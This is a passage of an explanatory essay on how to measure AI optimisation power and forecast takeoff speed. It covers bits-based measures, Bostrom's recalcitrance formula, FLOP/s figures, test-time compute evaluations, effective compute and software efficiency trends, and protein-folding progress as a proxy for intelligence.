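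The remedy is tempting because, when outcomes are uncertain, counting bits can rank an action above one with a higher average value. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimisation power of an action as the average number of bits over its possible results. Suppose the best of our eight outcomes is worth 100, the second-best 99 and the third-best 10. An action that guarantees the second-best scores 2 bits, while one that gives an even chance of the best and the third-best scores about 2.2 bits, although its average value is only 55.

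Altair proposes measuring optimisation by the growth rate of expected utility, the average utility of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Constant optimisation power would then mean exponential improvement, which Altair considers natural for systems that build on their own gains. But a growth rate needs a true zero, which utility lacks. Altair tries to find a natural zero in the state of having no resources, where a system can't do anything.

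*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a different formula. It measures each utility relative to that of the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. As before, the logarithm of the share gives the bits. The result no longer depends on the unit or zero of utility. If our eight outcomes are equally likely and have utilities from 0 to 7, the second-best scores 1.1 bits, because the top two outcomes account for 13 of the 28 units of utility.

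The post rejects this formula because it depends too heavily on the worst outcome. If we add a ninth outcome with a utility of minus one million and no chance of happening, the score for the second-best outcome rises from 1.1 bits to 2. According to the post, such an outcome can push the score as low as we like, but in this example it brings back the original measure. The formula also fails the case that motivated it. It was meant to capture the intuition that achieving the second-best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best. But the second-best of three always scores zero, because utility is measured from the worst outcome, which therefore adds nothing to the total, and the other two make up all of it.

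John Wentworth's proposal, the last in the comparison, translates utilities into probabilities. Each extra unit of utility doubles the probability that an imaginary distribution gives to an outcome. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome, using a code designed for that distribution. The translation is exact and preserves how much better one outcome is than another. But one bit is now just one unit of utility. If we multiply all the utilities by ten, an action that was 2 bits better than another becomes 20 bits better, although nobody's preferences have changed.

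There isn't much room for a better formula of this type. Suppose we want a measure that averages over possible results, rises whenever expected utility rises, is zero when expected utility stays the same, and doesn't depend on the utility scale's arbitrary unit and zero point. The only such measure is the gain in expected utility divided by a reference amount of utility, such as the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. Somebody has to choose that reference amount, as with the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure.

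### Bostrom's "optimization power"

The same phrase has a different meaning in Bostrom's takeoff formula, from the book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom defines optimization power as quality-weighted design effort, and recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. His term therefore refers to the effort put in, while Yudkowsky's refers to how rare the result is. A large laboratory that spent a year on a failed project would have applied a lot of optimization power in Bostrom's sense but might have achieved no bits in Yudkowsky's.

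Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Bostrom's formula needs a unit of effort as well as a unit of intelligence. Effort could be measured in hours of work, but Bostrom weights it by quality. To say whether an hour of an AI system's research is worth three human hours or three hundred, we need to know how capable the system is, which is what the formula was supposed to predict.

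In *Superintelligence 6*, written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) describes the formula as true by definition, since we can always divide effort by progress and call the result recalcitrance. We can use the formula to make predictions only if we also assume something about how recalcitrance behaves. Benthall compares two such assumptions, in both cases supposing that the effort a system puts into improving itself is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate and there is no explosion.

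However, whether recalcitrance rises or falls depends on the scale for intelligence, even when the research and the resulting systems are the same. In the earlier example, the same AI progress was an explosion in A and a straight line in C = −1/A. Suppose that research effort, in hours, is proportional to A, so that it grows tenfold as A goes from 1 to 10. Measured in A, the pace of progress grows a hundredfold, so recalcitrance falls to a tenth of its starting value. Measured in C, the pace stays constant, so recalcitrance rises tenfold.

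Bostrom did not intend the formula for calculation. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, replies to a critic by quoting Bostrom's remark that the equations are "intended for illustration only" and adds that treating intelligence as a single number is a simplification. That is a fair defence of the book, but it means the formula can't support a forecast of months rather than decades. A commenter on Grace's summary makes a similar complaint, granting that optimization power will increase as people become interested in a project, but noting that this happens to many projects and asking how large the increase would have to be to make this one unusual.

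Grace gives an example in which the feedback can be quantified. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, so their next improvements arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. The estimate is rough, but it uses only working time, which has a true zero, so it requires no unit of intelligence.

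## When does computing power become optimisation?

Computing power becomes optimisation when a program uses it to try possibilities and keep the better ones. The result depends partly on the machine's speed, but often far more on how the program chooses what to try next. Speed, unlike the program's method of choosing, has a standard unit, FLOP/s, though that unit leaves out a lot.

### What a FLOP/s figure leaves out

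Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak speed, which assumes that its arithmetic circuits never wait for data. Meta reported that its chips averaged 38 to 43 per cent of their peak speed while training Llama 3.1, a large language model. That range is normal for well-tuned software.

Peak speed also depends on how precise the numbers are. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rough rule that halving the number of bits per number doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Part of the growth in advertised FLOP/s therefore comes from making each operation less precise. Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce precision further.

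The wait for data is especially long when a language model generates text. In the simplest design, the chip fetches every weight from memory for each new token and uses it for only about 2 FLOP. Suppose a chip performs a quadrillion operations per second, reads 5 trillion bytes per second, and runs a model with 100 billion one-byte weights. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.2 milliseconds, but fetching the weights takes 20 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle 99 per cent of the time.

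The chip can make up for this by serving a hundred conversations at once, because each weight it fetches is then used in a hundred times as many calculations. But every conversation takes up some memory, and the memory may fill up first. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a system can be short of memory while it underuses both its arithmetic circuits and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads data. When the model reads a prompt, however, it can process many tokens together. As SemiAnalysis notes, that stage needs a lot of arithmetic and little bandwidth, so one FLOP/s figure can't describe both reading a prompt and writing a reply.

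These omissions can distort growth rates as well as levels. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. A modeller who estimated the size of an AI workforce from FLOP/s alone would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

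### From a teraflop to a training run

In 1997, the world's fastest supercomputer ran at about one teraFLOP/s, or a trillion operations per second. Nvidia's current Rubin chip is about 50,000 times as fast, though it calculates with much less precise numbers. AIMultiple lists a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 3,600 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, or 50 petaFLOP/s per chip.

A training run is an amount of computation, so the simplest way to put it on the same scale is to calculate how long each machine would take to do it. The largest known run is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies seldom publish these totals, so the estimates are rough and newer models may have used more. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels its figure speculative.

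The table also includes all the chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that they were equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, peaks at about one petaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

| Machine | Peak speed in FLOP/s | Time for Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Teraflop machine | 10¹² | 16 million years |
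| One Rubin chip (4-bit) | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 320 years |
| Rack of 72 Rubin chips (4-bit) | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4 years |
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 (16-bit) | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

At 40 per cent of peak speed, all these times would be two and a half times as long. The rows for Rubin especially understate training time, because the chip is several times slower with the more precise numbers that developers have usually needed.

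### The human brain in FLOP/s

Carlsmith (2020) estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The main method counts the signals that pass between brain cells at junctions called synapses. There are roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these per second, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

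A single Rubin chip therefore has about fifty times the speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. But Carlsmith's figures assume that somebody already has the right software, and that memory and bandwidth are no obstacle. As Carlsmith pointed out in 2020, existing computers already covered the plausible range, from a $10,000 chip at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to a $1 billion supercomputer at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but nobody could make either machine do what a person can.

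The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how little computing speed can matter. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. If we scale down the top of Carlsmith's range by number of neurons, the worm needs about 300 million FLOP/s, far less than a phone provides. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations.

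Creating the software can also take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites a program that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A laboratory could own a machine fast enough to run a human-level program and still have no practical way to find that program.

### Guessing and halving

We can measure the result of such a search in bits of optimisation power. Suppose a teraflop machine searches for a good design by pure guesswork, and creating and testing each candidate takes a million operations. The machine tests a million candidates per second, and the best of them will typically be about a one-in-a-million find, or about 20 bits. A machine a thousand times as fast tests a billion candidates per second, which raises the best find to about 30 bits.

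Each doubling of the number of guesses adds only one bit, so guessing a thousand times faster, or for a thousand times longer, adds only about ten. In a year, the teraflop machine would reach about 45 bits. If xAI had used all of Grok 4's training computation on such guesses, the best one would have reached about 69 bits, roughly enough to find one particular string of 14 letters.

A search can take far fewer trials if each one gives a clue about where to look next. For example, one player might think of a whole number from 1 to 1,048,576 (2²⁰) for another to guess. If the only answers are "right" and "wrong", finding it could take a million guesses. If the answers are "higher" and "lower", the guesser can halve the remaining range each time and needs about 20. At a million operations per guess, the teraflop machine would finish in 20 microseconds.

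Even a much weaker method can beat guesswork. The table includes one that rules out only 1 per cent of the remaining candidates at each trial.

| Method | Trials for 20 bits | Trials for 30 bits | Trials for 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Ruling out 1 per cent per trial | 1,380 | 2,070 | 2,760 |
| Halving | 20 | 30 | 40 |

With either of the better methods, the number of trials rises only in proportion to the bits, so a machine that is twice as fast gains twice as many bits in the same time. Faster hardware therefore helps much more when the method is already good.

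Training a neural network is a real example. To improve a network with 100 billion weights by trial and error, a programmer could nudge one weight, run the network again to see whether the error shrinks, and repeat this for every other weight. A single round of adjustments would take 100 billion runs. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, works out which way to adjust all the weights together, and takes about as much computation as three runs. That reduces the computation by a factor of about 30 billion, which is larger than the difference in speed between the teraflop machine and all of OpenAI's chips.

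Some problems don't allow this. A near miss at a strong password gives no information about the right one, so only more guesses help. It matters a great deal for a takeoff model whether AI research is more like guessing a password or playing the number game.

### What happens when models get more time

Language models provide some evidence, because we can vary how much computing power a trained model uses on a task. Researchers usually measure this "test-time compute" by the number of tokens the model processes. The most systematic test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much more test-time compute than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the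 runs they were told whether each answer was correct.

The next table gives the average gains in points. Because some budgets grew far more than others, the last column divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Extended budget | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
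| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, since more than 600 times the usual budget produced almost no improvement. TerminalBench looks flat only because its usual budget was already close to the extended one. All six models were still improving on it when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it is based on only twelve problems.

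The same contrast appears in computer security. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), bigger budgets raised success at hacking tasks but did not meaningfully improve the investigation of attacks.

On its own hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This resembles random guessing, where each doubling adds one bit of optimisation, but the mix of task lengths could also explain it. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. If a benchmark contains as many tasks of one to two hours as of two to four hours, and so on, each doubling of the budget gives the agent enough tokens for one more group of tasks of the same size. The curve would then have the same shape even if the agent worked methodically through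 every task.

A better test of whether models merely guess is to compare one long attempt with ten independent attempts that share the same total budget. If a model only made random guesses, splitting the budget would make no difference. If it builds on its earlier work, splitting should hurt. McFadyen and colleagues counted the ten attempts as a success if any one of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting raised the average score from 42 to 61 per cent, which suggests that long attempts often got stuck and a fresh start helped. On FrontierMath it added only 3 points, and the three newest models did better with one long attempt. Newer models generally gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks, so they seem to be getting better at making long work add up. (The comparison favours splitting, because in real research somebody has to recognise which of the ten answers is right.)

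Feedback matters too, as in the number game. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised their scores by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they weren't. On several benchmarks, most failed attempts ended long before the model ran out of tokens, because it kept giving essentially the same answer.

For takeoff, the most relevant case is an AI agent that tries to improve another AI model. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent trained models to do better on particular benchmarks. On simple arithmetic problems, it made about 90 per cent of its progress in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On competition mathematics, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agent used those tokens to refine its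 initial strategy instead of finding a better one. This is one experiment with one kind of agent, but it is a reason not to assume that research output rises in proportion to the tokens used.

The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models' time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Two forecasters who extrapolate the progress of the same models at different budgets could therefore get quite different dates.

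### What training totals miss

Forecasters and regulators often describe a model by the computing power used to train it. That figure covers a small part of the computing power a company uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to run models for customers and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, the final runs took less than a quarter of the total.

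In an article written with members of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI describes further uses of computing power that the usual totals leave out. One is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the computing power. The student's total excludes the computing power used to train the teacher and produce its outputs.

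Companies also use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained with unusually heavy use of such data, this took about a quarter as much computing power as pre-training. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Developers also need computing power for reward models, which score another model's answers during training so that it learns to produce better ones. They have to train the reward models and then run them on possibly millions of answers.

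Adding all of this to each model's total can count the same computation more than once. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP and five students with 10²⁴ FLOP each. Counting only a student's own training misses about 99 per cent of the computation behind it, but adding the teacher's training to every student counts the same 10²⁶ FLOP five times. A takeoff modeller can avoid both errors by using the total computation the company uses for research and development in a year, without dividing it among models.

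Even a complete count of FLOP would treat them all as equally useful. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o reasoning training, a later stage that teaches a model to work through problems at length. This training probably took less than 10 per cent as much computing power as GPT-4o's pre-training, but the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer on each question, so the comparison overstates what the training achieved by itself.

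OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is an example of the opposite. It was a much larger model, but it disappointed many people when it was released in early 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI itself considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

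## Can better software be counted as extra computing power?

Forecasters often treat better software as extra hardware. If a new training method produces an equally good model with a third of the computing power, they count each FLOP used with that method as three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this adjusted total effective compute, and defines it as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. "Software" here includes training data as well as algorithms.

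To measure the gain from better software, researchers fix a level of performance and divide the FLOP the old software needs to reach it by the FLOP the new software needs. Suppose a laboratory's software from last year reaches a certain test score with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and this year's reaches the same score with 3 × 10²⁴, giving a software factor of 3. If the laboratory has also bought four times as much hardware, it can train its next model with 36 × 10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to 108 × 10²⁴ FLOP with last year's software. Its effective compute has grown twelvefold, so the new model should do as well as one trained with last year's software on twelve times the hardware.

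Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.)

Effective compute has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that it doubled. But it measures what goes into a model, and a twelvefold increase doesn't make the model twelve times as capable. It appeals to modellers because it combines chips and research discoveries in one number, which is why Davidson's takeoff model uses it. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper chips, 2.5 for larger budgets and 3 for better algorithms, which gives about 11, and round down to 10. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in frontier training compute at 5 times a year since 2020, which would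 make effective compute grow 15 times a year with the same software factor.

### How fast does the software factor grow?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but does not rule out yearly growth factors from 2 to 6. Compounded over five years, efficiency would grow by a factor of 32 at the low end, 243 at the central estimate and 7,776 at the high end.

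The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates use newer models and other kinds of evidence. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used the length of tasks that models can complete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of running open models that reach a given score, and divided out the effect of cheaper chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used combined benchmark scores. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew a line through the models that reached each level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model.

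| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training, from time horizons | 3.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running finished models | 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 (2 to 50) |

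Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the Epoch AI piece with the guess of 10, now regards the evidence as shoddy. Companies seldom publish training compute, and the 2024 equation assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any time, which could make the result much too high or too low. Fitting a trend to only a few models can also give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the software factor would grow about 244 million times (5¹²) in a year.

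MIRI's figure is so high partly because it measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. Distillation from a larger model helps a lot with this, but much less with advancing the frontier. If the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP, a distilled copy might need a small fraction of that, but using the full 10²⁵ on distillation won't produce a model much better than the teacher. *The Closing Window* (2026), which gives a range of 3 to 60, warns that small, unmonitored clusters of chips could eventually train dangerous models, so catch-up rates suit its purpose. A takeoff model needs the rate at the frontier, which is probably lower.

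*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates to conclude that software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The paper simulates whether AI research could keep speeding up without any more chips or people. Research kept speeding up in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

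### A different factor at every scale

A single software factor makes sense only if new software saves the same proportion of computing power in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by rebuilding old methods and training models with them.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. The usual accounting assumes that these separate gains multiply, which would make the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as one with a pre-2017 design, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. They compare replacing a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern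 car. The car might run worse than the Model T did, because the parts don't fit together, and we would overestimate how much the modern engine contributed.

Next, they compared two designs at many sizes. The Transformer, which dates from 2017, is the basis of today's language models, while the older LSTM reads text one token at a time. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor. In both designs, the loss above the floor followed the same kind of curve:

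loss above the floor = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and A and α are constants that the researchers fitted to each design. α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so ten times as much computing power cuts the loss above the floor by 14 per cent for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. On these curves, this multiple nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computing power grows tenfold.

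The other improvement that depends on scale is a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data. Correcting this makes little difference at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but the difference grows above that.

Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain, the new division of the budget gave 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Ho and colleagues' equation implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. Better data and many small improvements might explain the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over a decade.

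The software factor depends on the baseline as much as on the budget. Suppose developers train ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Their software factor grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM. It stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design gives the same gain at every size. After the first year the developers invent nothing and only buy more chips, but using the LSTM as the baseline means counting part of the benefit as better software.

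This matters most for a takeoff driven by software alone, in which the number of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses projections from the same study for 2017 to 2025. When compute grew as it did historically, software efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. A modeller who applied the faster historical rate to a fixed stock of chips would predict a takeoff that is much too fast.

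### How far does the objection go?

The exact numbers are uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figures extend the curves about 100,000-fold. If the difference between the two values of α is up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent improvements still account for most of the total, so the study provides stronger evidence that scale matters than it does for any particular estimate of the effect's size.

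Ho and colleagues also looked for changes in α and found them negligible. But they used historical models, whose budgets grew over time, so it is hard to separate software that improved over time from software that worked better at scale. Even a small controlled experiment seems more convincing. Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the problem. Forethought cites two other studies of mixture-of-experts models, which found gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grew with the budget.

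*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using combinations of the model designs and datasets published each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a factor of 12 and better designs a factor of 3.7. Changing both together gave a factor of only about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, so these factors didn't multiply either. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything. If so, some software gains shrink with scale while others grow. Epoch AI adds that capabilities rose in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

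Another reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing, which gave them little reason to look for methods that suit small ones. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, or an AI system that had to improve itself on them, would look for those methods and might find more. That is plausible, but it means we can infer little from past rates about how such a search would go. Forethought points out that this uncertainty runs in both directions, because a future takeoff would start from much larger budgets, where there may be useful algorithms that nobody could have discovered at today's scale.

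One partial remedy is to let the software factor vary with the budget instead of fixing it at one number. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, reports that its results would stay the same if it made this change.

### What old software could never do

Better software can't always be expressed as a multiple of computing power. Suppose an old method never scores above 60 per cent on a test, however much computing power it gets, and a new method scores 70. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the factor is undefined in such cases, because no amount of computing power would let the old method match the new one.

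Many of the most important software improvements may have no meaningful equivalent in extra computing power. According to Patel and Han, much research on model design served mainly to make larger training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become impossibly slow. A 2019 training recipe with a 2026 budget might not produce a working model, so if we say a current model is equivalent to some number of FLOP with 2019 software, we may be describing a training run that nobody could have completed. Other improvements, such as FlashAttention, save time and energy without reducing the number of FLOP, so a FLOP comparison misses them.

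A modeller who can't compare the oldest and newest software directly can instead compare each generation with the one before it, at a level of performance both can reach, and multiply the gains. However, this combines gains measured at different levels of performance. If software gains vary with scale, the product depends on which levels the modeller chose.

### What a tenfold gain buys

A company can use better software to run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, or train a better one. Ryan Greenblatt tries to work out the terms of this trade in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an openly speculative essay from an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt guesses that, once AI can do all of AI research, a tenfold gain in effective compute could buy three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and about 1.2 standard deviations of quality, all at once.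 (In a profession with a normal spread of ability, one standard deviation is the distance from the median to the 84th percentile.)

Greenblatt's median guess for the first year after that point is six tenfold gains, with these results:

| | At full automation | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Copies × speed | 1 million | 4 billion |
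| Quality | Close to the best human researchers | About 6 standard deviations above the best |

The first two rows follow from the assumptions with some rounding, since 3⁶ is 729 and 1.25⁶ is about 3.8. The quality row is much less certain. It rests partly on exam results, where GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Greenblatt also considers measuring quality by rank, with each tenfold gain in effective compute moving a model up the ranking of human professionals by a factor of 20, for example from 200th place to 10th. This may work better around the level of the best humans, but Greenblatt thinks it predicts too little progress beyond them. Effective compute therefore doesn't remove the need for a scale of intelligence, because someone still has to judge how much one model improves on another.

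The three benefits can't replace one another freely. Multiplying copies by speed treats a million researchers at normal speed as equal to 20,000 who work 50 times as fast. The two groups would take equally long to test a million separate ideas, but if every step depends on the one before, a fast researcher finishes a year's work in about a week, while adding researchers at normal speed saves no time.

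Extra copies are an even poorer substitute for quality. Tadepalli points out that the standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its output per chip on those tasks. If only output per chip improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only the share of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Output per chip was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulations. It depends on the cost of running models, so a factor that measures only savings in training can miss it. Within a single task, the model still treats better work and cheaper work as interchangeable, which is easier to accept for fixing a bug than for choosing what to research.

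## Can protein-folding performance stand in for intelligence?

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, but a takeoff modeller also needs to know how good the result is. One option is to choose a hard task and use AI's score on it as a proxy for intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. Protein folding is an attractive choice because researchers have checked computer predictions against laboratory measurements since 1994, and the predictions went from mediocre to excellent between 2016 and 2020.

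Protein-folding performance is still a poor proxy for intelligence, mainly because a program can master protein folding and be good at nothing else. But its history is useful evidence about how much extra computing power improves performance, and about whether AI progress comes gradually or in jumps.

### How the contest scores a prediction

Proteins, which do most of the chemical work in living cells, are chains of units called residues. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines what the protein can do. Measuring a shape in the laboratory is slow, so biologists want to calculate it from the sequence of residues. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an early estimate that a moderate-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. On Yudkowsky's measure, picking out one of them would take about 1,000 bits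 of optimisation, far more than random guessing could achieve.

Every two years, teams test their methods in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures they have not yet published, and the organisers give the teams only the sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. Teams cannot look up the answers, but they may know the structure of a similar protein and use it as a template.

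The usual score for a single protein is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and calculate the share of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a protein are usually 1 to 2 ångströms apart.) The score is the average of the four shares, so 60, 75, 90 and 95 per cent give a score of 80. Biologists informally treat a score of about 90 as equal to a laboratory measurement, since measurements have errors too.

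Each cutoff is twice the one before, so the score behaves roughly like a logarithm of the error. If every residue were 7 ångströms out of place, the prediction would score 25. Each halving of that error would add 25 points, giving 50 at 3.5 ångströms, 75 at 1.75 and 100 at just under 0.9. Further accuracy would not raise the score, because 100 is the maximum.

### The winning scores

The best guide to progress is performance on the hardest class of single proteins, those with no template. The table gives the leading team's median score.

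| Contest | Best median score, hardest proteins | Leading team |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Roughly 30 to 50 | Academic groups |
| 2016 | About 40 | Academic group |
| 2018 | 59 | AlphaFold (DeepMind) |
| 2020 | 87 | AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) |

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92 across all the proteins in the 2020 contest, easy and hard. Each contest uses new proteins, so differences of a few points between years mean little, but these jumps are much larger.

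Specialists reacted differently to the two AlphaFold results. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi considered the 2018 result impressive but within the usual bounds of academic progress, if somewhat faster. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018), the blogger automatic-ally estimated that the 2018 gain was about 1.8 times the recent average, and that about two more gains of that size would take the score to 100. AlphaFold 2 closed more than two-thirds of the remaining gap in a single contest. According to AlQuraishi, the advance was so thorough that the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains.

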